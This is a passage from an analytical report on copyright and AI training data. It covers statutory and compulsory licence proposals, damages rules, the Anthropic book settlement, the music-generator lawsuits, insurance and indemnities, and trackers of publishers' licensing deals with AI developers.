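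Under a safe harbour, a company pays to meet the standard, and that cost does not depend on the value of the works. The company may misjudge the standard and lose in court, which Picker considers a substantial threat to a new company when the law is unclear. Under a statutory licence, the company knows its use is legal, but politicians and lobbyists negotiate the terms, and the fee is likely to reflect the value of the works.

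Fair use, like a safe harbour, lets a developer train AI on copyrighted work without paying royalties, but the developer cannot be sure its training qualifies until a court rules.

Congress created the first statutory music licence to prevent a monopoly. In the early 1900s the Aeolian Company made player pianos, which play music from perforated paper rolls. It signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers for the right to make rolls of their songs. Publishers had no established right to payment for rolls, but Aeolian hoped the courts or Congress would create one. Congress did so in 1909, but it also provided that once an owner had allowed one company to make a roll or record of a song, any other company could do the same for two cents a copy.

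Cable television companies at first carried broadcast programmes without paying for them. In 1976 Congress required them to pay, but gave them a statutory licence so that they did not have to negotiate with the owner of every programme. The fees depended on revenue, with lower rates for small systems. Yet most American towns had only one cable company, because it cost too much to lay a second network. The cost of compute could limit the number of frontier developers in the same way, even if training data became cheap.

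Terms set by Congress can also harm a technology. Picker thinks a 1992 statute may have caused digital tape recorders to fail by imposing royalties and copy controls on them. He uses these episodes as illustrations and does not measure how many companies entered a market because of any of the licences.

### A statutory licence for training data

The fullest case for applying this method to AI is Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament. It compares four rules. Developers could train without paying, train without paying unless the owner opts out, negotiate licences, or pay a regulated fee under a statutory licence. In his model, the value of AI to its users is

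*A* = σ^γ × *D* × μ^*m*

*D* is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. μ is the supply of new works as a fraction of the amount needed to replace works that go out of date, and it cannot exceed 1. The exponents γ and *m* set how much missing works and stale works matter, respectively.

Suppose both exponents are 1. If training is free but creators produce 20% less than the amount needed, μ is 0.8 and AI loses a fifth of its value. If developers negotiate licences that pay for enough new work but cover only half of the existing works, σ is 0.5 and AI loses half its value. The 20% drop is realistic for at least one industry, since Peukert cites several studies of stock photography sites in which human contributions fell by about 20% after generative AI arrived.

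A statutory licence does best under most of his assumptions, because it makes almost all existing works available and pays for new ones. An opt-out without payment does worst. The best royalty is roughly the smallest one that keeps the supply of new works high enough, since anything above that mainly raises prices. AI users would bear most of the cost.

In his ProMarket essay, Peukert proposes that a public authority or collecting society sell every developer a blanket licence to train on copyrighted web material. A rate-setting board would review the fee periodically, and larger companies would pay more. He argues that the licence would bring in new developers, but his model does not show whether it would, because it represents the AI industry as one firm facing more or less competition.

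A small developer would save the cost of finding copyright owners and negotiating with them. Peukert's study cites an estimate that clearing the rights to old works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them, so the saving could be very large. The developer would also avoid lawsuits over training and, if the fee were a percentage of revenue, would pay nothing until it had sales.

A percentage royalty leaves room for more firms than a fixed charge does only when firms differ in size. In the earlier entry model, an extra cost of $500 million per firm reduced the number of firms from nine to seven. A royalty of 32% of revenue would have the same effect, because each of the seven equal firms would pay $500 million. When firms differ in size, a 5% royalty would take $500,000 from a developer with sales of $10 million and $500 million from one with sales of $10 billion.

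A share of revenue would also bring in nothing from open-weight models that developers give away. Copyright owners would probably ask for a minimum fee to cover those models. If regulators set that minimum high, the licence would become a fixed cost again.

Many owners object to losing the right to refuse, as writers did over the Google Books settlement. One British author told Chin, "I do not want my books to be digitized", and a 79-year-old nature writer feared that people would use her photographs to vilify the animals in them. A statutory licence would satisfy Chin's view that Congress should make such decisions, but these writers would still be unable to refuse. Owners also have reason to distrust regulated prices. Congress left the two-cent fee for rolls and records unchanged until 1978, while consumer prices rose roughly sixfold.

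Neither side of the AI dispute is asking for a statutory licence, according to Complete Music Update (2025). The European Parliament did not adopt Peukert's recommendation either. On March 10, 2026, it approved a report on copyright and generative AI that, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, rejects a global licence with flat-rate payments and favours voluntary collective licences for each sector. A flat payment differs from the royalty in Peukert's model. Parliament also asked the European Commission to look for a way to pay copyright owners for past training. The report does not change the law. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) describes the final text as not decisive enough on fair payment.

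Under the Parliament's approach, a small developer could sign one agreement each for books, news and music instead of thousands. But the collecting societies could ask for a high price, and a voluntary licence normally covers only the works of owners who join, so it would leave out orphan works, whose owners can't be found. An earlier study for the Parliament, described in The Global Legal Post's *‘Blistering’ EU report calls for copyright reform*, instead suggested compulsory payment through a collective licence or a levy on AI outputs. The levy would grow with use, so a developer with few customers would owe little.

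### A licence that exclusive deals would trigger

In her ProMarket essay, García proposes a narrower rule that she calls a compulsory access licence. A publisher could sell one developer exclusive access to its archive for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the archive at a regulated rate, and the publisher could not refuse. The licence would apply only to publishers that made exclusive deals.

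The regulated rate would deliberately be a little worse than what the parties could negotiate in a well-functioning market. Economists call this a penalty default, a rule that gives people a reason to make their own agreement instead. García aims to discourage exclusive deals without having a regulator set the price of every archive. Like the 1909 music licence, her proposal would take effect only after the owner had made a deal with somebody.

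The licence would cap what a small developer pays for an archive that a competitor had licensed exclusively. A six-month wait would matter little for old books but a great deal for news. The licence would not help the developer with the millions of owners who have signed no deals, or with a publisher that offers everyone the same non-exclusive licence for $50 million a year. It would therefore do little if high prices keep start-ups out more often than exclusivity does.

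Publishers would lose the premium buyers pay for exclusivity. They could also find it hard to negotiate with other developers during the six months if those developers expected a lower regulated rate at the end. A higher rate would solve that problem, but start-ups might be unable to pay it. García accepts that the proposal faces legal, economic and political difficulties, but thinks careful design can deal with many of them.

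### Lower statutory damages

Congress could also reduce the damages a developer owes when it loses. The law already lets a court award as little as $200 per work against an infringer who had no reason to know that the copying was illegal. Congress could make $200 the minimum for every AI training case, or cap total damages at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 4%. Under a 4% cap, a developer with $30 million in assets and $20 million in annual revenue would owe at most $800,000.

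| Rule | Minimum owed for 40,000 books | Minimum owed for 1 million books |
|---|---|---|
| $750 per work, as now | $30 million | $750 million |
| $200 per work | $8 million | $200 million |
| Total capped at 4% of annual revenue | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

Cutting the minimum to $200 would let this developer survive a judgment over 40,000 books. It would not help in a case over a million books, because either $200 million or $750 million would bankrupt the company. A competitor with $1 billion in assets would save $550 million in the same case. Lower damages per work could therefore help large developers more than small ones when the datasets are large. A cap tied to revenue would protect the small developer in both cases and make it easier to reassure investors. Neither change would cover the developer's own legal fees or stop a court from ordering it to withdraw its model.

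Copyright owners can object that damages must far exceed the price of a licence, because owners do not discover every infringement or win every case. If a licence costs $100 per book and the owner has a one in ten chance of detecting the copying and winning, buying the licence is cheaper only when damages exceed $1,000 per book. If damages were $200 per book, a developer that copied without permission would expect to pay $20. Damages that low would also make it harder for individual authors to sue, since many can prove only a small loss and rely on statutory damages to make a case worth a lawyer's time.

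Barnett's proposal to protect developers that make a good-faith effort to license answers part of this objection, because developers that never tried would still face the full damages. How much the proposal helped a small developer would depend on what courts counted as a good-faith effort. If courts expected the developer to approach the owner of every work, it would still have to pay most of the transaction costs that make licensing so hard for small companies.

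## What lawsuits cost developers of different sizes

Copyright owners have sued developers ranging from Anthropic to a legal search company with a few million dollars. The largest cost so far is Anthropic's settlement with book authors and publishers, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on July 20, 2026.

### The Anthropic book settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over 482,460 books, or about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) describes this as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April, according to Judge Martínez-Olguín's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

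Anthropic had kept more than seven million pirated books, many of them duplicates. A book qualified for payment only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and its owner had registered it with the Copyright Office in time to claim statutory damages. The owners of other books received no payment but can still sue.

The owners of the listed books gave up their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied those books before August 25, 2025. They kept any claims over its models' output and over anything Anthropic did after that date. Anthropic also got no permission for future training, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser. The settlement therefore avoids the problem that led Judge Chin to reject the Google Books deal.

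Anthropic still faces some legal risk after the settlement. Owners of 1,802 books opted out in time, and some have sued separately. Statutory damages on those books could range from $1.4 million to $270 million. Several people have also appealed against the settlement's approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

### Why the range of damages encourages settlement

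Judge Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use, and a trial in December 2025 would have decided how much Anthropic owed. The jury could have set damages almost anywhere within a very wide range.

| Award per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
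| $150,000, the maximum if it was wilful | $72.4 billion |

Claims Journal put the potential damages at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that would require many more books than the final list contains.

If Anthropic expected to pay the minimum but saw a probability *p* of the highest award, its expected loss in millions of dollars would be 362 + *p*(72,369 − 362). This reaches $1.5 billion when *p* is 1.6%. If Anthropic were sure that no jury would find wilful infringement, an 8% chance of the $30,000 award would give the same expected loss. A company that fears bankruptcy would settle for that much at even lower probabilities. A losing defendant must also normally post a bond to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal, so the defendant may run out of money before a higher court can reduce the award.

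The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision that let them sue as a class. Martínez-Olguín added that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might have violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits excessive awards, and that a defendant's finances can worsen during years of appeals.

### The settlement compared with funding and compute

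In September 2025, three days before it disclosed the amount of the settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Its annualized revenue was then more than $5 billion, so the settlement equaled about 12% of the money raised, or about 30% of a year's revenue. By February 2026, annualized revenue had reached $14 billion, and the settlement equaled 11% of it.

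Anthropic was also able to pay in instalments. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million in each of September 2026 and September 2027. Going public brought the last payment forward. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported in November that it was due within 30 days of the share sale. That payment is about 0.6% of the $81.3 billion. A company growing this fast can pay for old copying with money it raises later, while one that has stopped growing has to use money it already has.

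The earlier argument that compute matters more than liability depended on how much each costs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, Anthropic's settlement cost more than a single training run for a frontier model. But Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. Anthropic's settlement is a one-time payment equal to 30% of that year's spending.

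A frontier developer can afford a bill of this size, but it might not be able to pay the same price per work for everything it trained on. News publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works, which would cost about $33 billion at $3,100 each.

### The same claim against three defendants

Suppose the owners of these 482,460 books sued three developers that had all downloaded them from shadow libraries. The first is a frontier developer with the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in 2025. The others are a start-up with $100 million and a university research group that spends $5 million a year.

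Each developer would first have to pay its own lawyers. Anthropic has not published its legal bill, but the authors' lawyers reported 22,490 hours of work by December 2025, worth $18 million at their average rate of about $790 an hour. They also claimed $3 million in expenses. A reasonable guess for the cost of defending a case like this one, which never reached trial, is therefore $20 million.

| Cost | Frontier developer | Start-up | University group |
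|---|---|---|---|
| Legal defence, $20 million | 0.2% of its money | 20% of its money | 4 years' budget |
| Minimum award, $362 million | 2.8% | 3.6 times its money | 72 years' budget |
| Settlement, $1.5 billion | 11.5% | 15 times | 300 years' budget |
| Maximum award, $72.4 billion | 5.6 times its money | 724 times | 14,500 years' budget |

Even the minimum award would bankrupt the start-up, so the difference between $750 and $150,000 per book matters only to the frontier developer. Defence costs matter far more to the start-up, which would lose a fifth of its money even if it won. A court can order the losing side in a copyright case to pay the winner's legal fees, but the start-up would have to stay in business until then.

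A university group may be safer than a start-up, despite having far less money. US courts must waive statutory damages when a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive reasonably believed its copying was fair use. After *Bartz*, a university would find it harder to claim that belief about books from a shadow library. State universities have stronger protection because the Constitution bars most damages claims against states in federal court, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that this covers copyright. A judge could still order a state university to stop the copying. A nonprofit AI group that is not an educational institution, library or archive gets neither protection.

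All three developers could have avoided most of this liability by buying second-hand copies, which at $10 each would have cost $4.8 million plus scanning. The start-up could afford that, and the university group would need about a year's budget. Buying copies would no longer be enough if courts required licences for training.

### Ross Intelligence and Stability AI

Ross Intelligence closed four years before any court decided whether it had broken the law. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. That December, Ross announced that it would shut down the next month because the lawsuit had prevented it from raising more money. Its largest funding round, in 2017, had brought in $8.7 million. Ross lost on fair use in February 2025.

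Ross might have struggled anyway, but there was demand for what it sold. Casetext, another start-up that competed with Westlaw, stayed in business, and Thomson Reuters bought it for $650 million in 2023. Ross is the clearest case of a copyright claim removing a small AI developer, although it made a search tool and was never close to the frontier.

Lawsuits seem to have done less damage to Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company raised $101 million in October 2022, and artists and Getty Images sued it three months later. By early 2024 it was short of cash, mainly because of computing costs. Forbes reported that it had been on course to spend $99 million on computing in 2023, against revenue of about $11 million. In June 2024 investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt.

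Getty lost most of its British case against Stability AI in November 2025, though its American lawsuit and the artists' case continued. Universal had agreed in October to develop music tools with Stability AI, although it had no lawsuit against the company to settle, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner announced its own partnership with Stability AI in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*.

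Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said in 2025 that the company had spent millions of dollars on this one dispute and could not afford to pursue every infringement. The high cost of suing may benefit small developers, because few copyright owners will spend millions suing a company that cannot pay.

### Suno and Udio

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups that generate songs from written descriptions. The two start-ups' experience since then is the best test so far of how start-ups cope with large claims over training data, because both survived and they responded differently.

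Suno had already raised $125 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Sacra, an investment research site. It raised another $250 million at a $2.45 billion valuation in November 2025 and more than $400 million at $5.4 billion in June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license its music to the company. Suno later signed deals with the music companies BMG and Believe.

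Universal and Sony kept suing Suno. Their first case covers 560 recordings, with statutory damages of at most $84 million. In September 2026 they filed another over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Damages on those could range from $45 million to $9 billion, and the higher figure is well above Suno's value. Suno asked the judge to pause the new case until he rules on fair use in the first. The motions that could decide the first case aren't due until June 22, 2027, three years after it began (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)).

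In July 2026, a Munich court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright and must disclose the revenue it made from the infringement, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). The publisher Round Hill sued both Suno and Anthropic, seeking up to $1 billion from each. The full amount would be more than three years of Suno's revenue at the rate of $300 million a year it had reached by February 2026, but only about 1% of what Anthropic raised by going public.

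On September 9, 2026, Suno also retired its old models and launched v6, which it says it trained from scratch without recordings from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) describes the new training data as a mixture of licensed music and records of which songs users preferred. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that Universal and Sony allege Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music.

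Udio had less money than Suno, having launched in April 2024 with $10 million, and it settled sooner, with Universal in October 2025 and Warner a month later. It accepted what the industry calls a walled garden, in which users cannot download their songs or distribute them elsewhere. Suno refused those terms and kept downloads, though it later capped them. A Universal executive indicated that this refusal was a key reason Universal and Suno had not settled (Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*).

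Udio settled with Universal and Warner, but Sony, the only major label without a deal, sued it again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The new case covers 30,000 tracks (Mixmag, *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*). Even the minimum award would be $22.5 million, more than twice the money Udio had at its launch.

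Suno's money probably helped it hold out for better terms, although two companies are too few to be sure. Udio may also have preferred a product that the labels would support. In either case, the labels could weaken Udio as a competitor without closing it, because songs are worth less to users who cannot take them elsewhere.

Meanwhile Spotify, a much larger company, announced a deal with the label Universal in May 2026 that will let its subscribers make AI covers and remixes of some artists' songs. This is close to what Carrier and Slater feared, because an established company with a licence can compete while start-ups are still paying to defend themselves.

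### Whether the lawsuits deterred investors

Investors have put more than $650 million into Suno since the record companies sued it. In *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026), Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, which led the November 2025 round, says she is betting on people's new habit of making songs for their own enjoyment. She declined to discuss what would happen if Suno lost and had to pay the music industry a share. Anthropic also raised its $13 billion while the authors' claims were unresolved.

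Investors in AI start-ups are in a very different position from investors in digital music after Napster. Record labels sued Napster's investor Hummer Winblad, but copyright owners have not routinely sued AI investors, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* makes such claims harder to win. AI start-ups also have revenue much earlier than Napster did, so investors can see where the money for a settlement might come from.

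But investors may have taken the legal risk into account even at this high valuation. If they thought Suno would be worth $7.2 billion without the lawsuits and saw a one in four chance of losing everything, they would value it at $5.4 billion, and outsiders could not tell that the lawsuits had cut its value by a quarter. We also seldom hear about companies that failed to raise money. On this evidence, lawsuits do not stop investors from backing a start-up that is growing very fast, though Ross's experience suggests that a slower one may find no backers.

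### Discovery and the loss of data

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence to the other, a process called discovery. In the New York Times's case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI can assign engineers and lawyers to such a task, but a start-up often has to take people off building its next model to find the training records.

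Discovery can also make the claim larger. According to Lazarus, the record companies said evidence from Suno showed it had trained on millions of their tracks, then sought to add more than 61,000 recordings to the case. The judge told them to bring a separate case, so they filed one over 60,202 recordings. The maximum damages rose from $84 million to about $9.1 billion. A developer that kept poor records may be unable to show that it did not use a particular work.

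Losing training data can cost a developer more than paying for it if the developer has to replace its models. Anthropic has to destroy its pirated files, but it told the court that none of them had been used to train its commercially released language models, so it keeps its models. One author asked for the models themselves to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement. Suno did replace all its models, and it had hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. A start-up that had spent $40 million of its $100 million on a single model would need another $40 million to replace it, and would have nothing to sell until the new model was ready.

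### Insurance and promises to customers

Small companies normally insure themselves against losses they could not bear, but standard business liability policies in the United States exclude most copyright claims, apart from those over the company's own advertisements. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Developers can look for specialist cover, but insurers are wary of offering it because one ruling on fair use could lead to claims against many developers at once.

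The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is less than the minimum award for the books in Anthropic's case. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A start-up with $100 million cannot set aside enough to be useful.

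A start-up without insurance is also less able to protect its customers against copyright claims over AI-generated text. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered many of their business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to defend them against such claims and pay any damages. The promise comes with conditions, such as keeping the product's filters switched on.

A start-up can offer the same indemnity wording but may not be able to pay. Suppose it has 200 business customers, and a ruling against its model costs each of them $2 million. It would owe $400 million and could pay at most a quarter of that, assuming it had spent nothing on its own defence. The claims would probably arrive together, because all the customers use the same model, so the start-up could not rely on one customer's fees to cover another's loss. Open-weight models usually come with no indemnity,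 because their licences disclaim responsibility for how they perform. IBM is an exception and offers one for its open-weight Granite models.

It is unclear how many customers have chosen a large developer for this reason. Copyright owners have mostly sued developers rather than their business customers, so offering this reassurance has cost large developers little.

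## Who signs training-data licences, and on what terms

A developer can also limit its legal exposure by paying copyright owners before they sue. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have all bought licences since 2023, but they keep most of the contracts secret. The public knows about them from trackers, which are lists that researchers, journalists and consultants compile from press releases, company accounts and leaks.

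### The terms of eleven deals

Most of the dates and prices below come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations firm's collection of press reports, updated on November 26, 2026. Most of the contract lengths come from *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* by Media and the Machine, a newsletter that follows this market. *The Economics of AI Training Data* records which deals are exclusive. The Suno entry draws on Cravath's *AI Newsletter January 2026* (2026). A training licence lets the developer use the material to build a model, and a display licence lets it show summaries, quotations and links in answers.

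Companies seldom announce renewals, so the last column mostly compares the reported length with the date.

| Buyer and seller | Signed | Reported price | Length | Exclusive? | Covers | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Associated Press | July 2023 | Undisclosed | 2 years | No | Training, display | First term over, renewal unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, Axel Springer | Dec. 2023 | About $13 million a year | 3 years | No | Training, display | First term ends this month |
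| Google, Reddit | Feb. 2024 | About $60 million a year | 2.5 years | No | Training, search | First term over by about August, but still listed as current |
| OpenAI, News Corp | May 2024 | Over $250 million in total | 5 years | Doubtful | Training, display | Yes, until 2029 |
| Microsoft, Informa (Taylor & Francis) | May 2024 | Over $10 million, then yearly payments | Until 2027 | No | Access to academic work | Yes |
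| Unnamed developer, Wiley | 2024 | $23 million | One-off | No | Training on published books | Paid in full |
| Microsoft, HarperCollins | Nov. 2024 | $5,000 per book | 3 years | No | Training | Yes, until about late 2027 |
| OpenAI, Washington Post | April 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not stated | Display | Probably |
| Amazon, New York Times | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Not stated | Training, display | Probably |
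| Suno, Warner Music | Nov. 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No | Training | Yes |
| Meta, News Corp | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | No | Training, chatbot answers | Yes, until at least 2029 |

News Corp licenses its material through separate deals. Its deal with OpenAI left out its book publisher, HarperCollins, which then licensed some of its non-fiction to Microsoft. Microsoft needed each author's permission, and HarperCollins gives the author half the money. Barcott (2025) recounts in *How the growing market for training data is eroding the AI case* that the price became public because authors told the Authors Guild about it. Barcott has put his own books up for licensing, so he has an interest in a high price.

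### How much the largest buyers account for

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public data deals. Four are lawsuits rather than deals, including the New York Times's case against OpenAI, which leaves 69. OpenAI made 22 of the 69, and the five large buyers in the table below made 34, about half.

Everything-PR's newer list has 45 entries and gives those five companies a much larger share.

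| Buyer | Jia and colleagues, lawsuits removed | Everything-PR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | 24 |
| Google | 6 | 6 |
| Amazon | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 |
| All others | 35 | 8 |
| **Share of the five** | **49%** | **82%** |

The two lists differ mainly because Everything-PR covers publishers and online platforms, while Jia and colleagues also include hospitals, musicians and voice actors, who often deal with smaller companies. A third list, Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), had recorded 91 public deals by June 2026. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as either Microsoft or Meta. OpenAI accounts for between a quarter and a half of the recorded deals, depending on the list.

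Undisclosed buyers and deals could raise or lower these shares. Twelve of the 69 deals have no single named buyer. Academic publishers tend to report the money but not the customer's name. If one of the five companies was the buyer in all twelve, their share would rise from 49% to 67%. But a start-up that buys a small dataset rarely makes the news, so the lists probably miss more small buyers than large ones.

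JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Media and the Machine that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That would mean between 4,550 and 9,100 private deals. This is one person's guess, but even if it is ten times too high, most deals are missing from the lists.

The public record of licences can be misleading because developers may not announce every deal. Anthropic had announced none by June 2026, but Marty Pesis, whose company Troveo sells data to developers, thinks it has paid for content privately. In November Adweek reported that Anthropic had licensed election results from the Associated Press, which neither company has confirmed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that frontier developers have not confirmed buying from data brokers, despite allegations and some preliminary evidence that they do. Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter,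 thinks OpenAI is trying to show media companies that it takes them seriously, so its lead in announced licences may partly reflect a greater willingness to publicise deals.

Counting deals also gives each one the same weight. Google's trial programme for news publishers, which covered more than 400 publications by October 2026, accounts for only two entries in Everything-PR's list, while OpenAI's deal with the Indian Express Group, reportedly worth about $3 million a year, accounts for one entry. Nobody can calculate shares by value, because 57 of the 73 entries in Jia and colleagues' list have no price listed.

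### Exclusive licences are rare

Few training-data licences appear to be exclusive, which weakens the argument that they shut rivals out. The research firm Outsell analysed more than seventy deals with news and academic publishers and found that most were non-exclusive (*AI Licensing*). Shutterstock has licensed images to OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, as well as to Reka, a much smaller developer.

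*The Economics of AI Training Data* marks only three of 24 major deals as exclusive. Two are investments in companies: Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Salesforce bought the data management company Informatica. The third is OpenAI's licence from News Corp. But News Corp announced a deal with Apple in October 2025 and signed with Meta five months later, so any exclusivity must have been narrow or brief.

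Sellers have good reason to refuse exclusivity, since supplying a second buyer costs them almost nothing. News Corp receives about $50 million a year from OpenAI, partly as credits for using OpenAI's technology, and up to $50 million from Meta. For exclusive access to the same archive, OpenAI would have to pay roughly what the two companies together pay now, and more if a third buyer were interested.

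Shishene Jing, who investigated the AI industry at the Federal Trade Commission, disputes Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory in her ProMarket essay. She thinks exclusive licences threaten competition more lastingly than the legal precedent set by ordinary licences. Exclusive licences have been rare, at least among public deals. Buying a large stake in a supplier may be a more effective way to deny data to rivals, although other suppliers such as Mercor still serve several AI labs.

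A non-exclusive licence can still be too expensive. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year, according to Press Gazette. By 2026 it had agreements with about 35 publishers, according to a study by the Open Markets Institute cited in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026). The institute campaigns against monopolies. At those rates, 35 licences would cost $35 million to $175 million a year, and News Corp costs far more than the top rate. A start-up with $100 million could afford a few of these licences but not all of them.

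Credits can also tie a publisher to one AI company. If News Corp builds its own products with OpenAI's technology, changing supplier will be costly. A rival developer would then have trouble winning News Corp as a customer, but it could still license News Corp's articles.

### From training to retrieval

Many early deals licensed content for training. Shutterstock reportedly earned more than $100 million from them, and Wiley supplied old books for a single payment. Developers now increasingly pay to use content for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the developer's software searches for relevant articles and passes them to the model, which bases its answer on them.

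Media and the Machine counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, an online dashboard, classifies 32 of its entries by purpose. Seven are training deals, all with Shutterstock, 24 are retrieval deals, all with publishers it classes as news media, and one covers both purposes. The dashboard leaves many entries unclassified, including the News Corp deal, so these counts understate how much text developers have licensed for training.

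The change makes commercial sense. Developers have already trained on the old articles, but a model has no information about events after its training data ends. Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI includes a single payment for training and a larger annual fee. Publishers need the income because chatbots send them few readers. According to Price, OpenAI's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor OpenAI sent to a publisher's site.

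A licence that charges by use removes most of the disadvantage that a small new developer faces under a flat fee. Suppose an established company answers 10 billion questions a year from a news archive and a start-up answers 100 million. A flat fee of $20 million would cost the large company 0.2 cents per answer and the start-up 20 cents. If both instead paid half a cent per answer, the large company would owe $50 million and the start-up $500,000.

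Some sellers now charge per use. People Inc. sells articles to Microsoft this way, and the British publisher Reach has a similar arrangement with Amazon. The largest deals, including News Corp's, still seem to be mostly fixed payments.

Even if a court sided with OpenAI and ruled that training is fair use, start-ups would still have to pay fees to retrieve news articles. Sag points out that answers based on retrieved articles often contain direct quotations or close paraphrases, which may infringe copyright even if the training did not. So if the cost of news keeps start-ups out of the market, liability for training data is only partly responsible.

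Google's search engine gives it an advantage over start-ups in getting publishers' content without a licence. Courtney Radsch, who co-wrote the Open Markets study, explains in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that publishers cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI products without becoming harder to find in its search results. They can block a start-up's crawler without losing search visibility. Since May 2026, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal has blocked all crawlers by default, except about 60 that it has approved.

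Radsch also objects to pricing retrieval separately from training. A model can summarise today's news fluently only because its developer trained it on earlier writing, so in her view a fee for retrieval alone leaves that writing unpaid for. If publishers succeeded in charging for both, established developers would owe money for models they had already built, and a new developer would have to pay more before it had any revenue.

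### Marketplaces and collective licences

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch said that even OpenAI has only a couple of people negotiating deals with publishers. More than a dozen companies now act as intermediaries, up from a handful in 2024.

Some publishers license their articles through marketplaces open to any approved buyer. Microsoft opened one with eight invited publishers and was itself the first AI buyer, for its chatbot Copilot, according to CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). The software company Snowflake signed 17 publishers in June 2026, for reported six-figure sums, so that its business customers can use their articles in AI agents. A small AI developer could benefit from this arrangement without buying a licence, because a customer that already has licensed news needs only a model to read it.

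Two start-ups pay publishers half of the relevant revenue instead of a fixed sum. ProRata, which runs a search engine that answers questions, has signed more than 500 publications. Bria signed an agreement in March 2026 with the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body whose roughly 2,200 members can each choose whether to take part. Sharing revenue suits a company with no sales yet, but half is a very large share for one that also has to pay for compute. A frontier developer could hardly accept those terms from every kind of rights owner.

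Collecting societies also offer AI licences. Peukert lists those from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. The societies designed these mainly for companies that use articles in internal AI systems, such as a drug company that wants a chatbot to summarise research papers. Training a model for sale to the public is a different use. Sag doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center has permission from all the owners whose AI rights it claims to offer.

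Jing sees a risk in collective licensing for small developers. Copyright owners now have little reason to sue them, but a collecting society could cheaply make standard demands of thousands of companies, as some patent owners do when they send small businesses letters asking for a few thousand dollars each. Start-ups might therefore find it harder to avoid paying for licences, although collective licensing might also make payment easier.

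### Standard terms and charges per crawl
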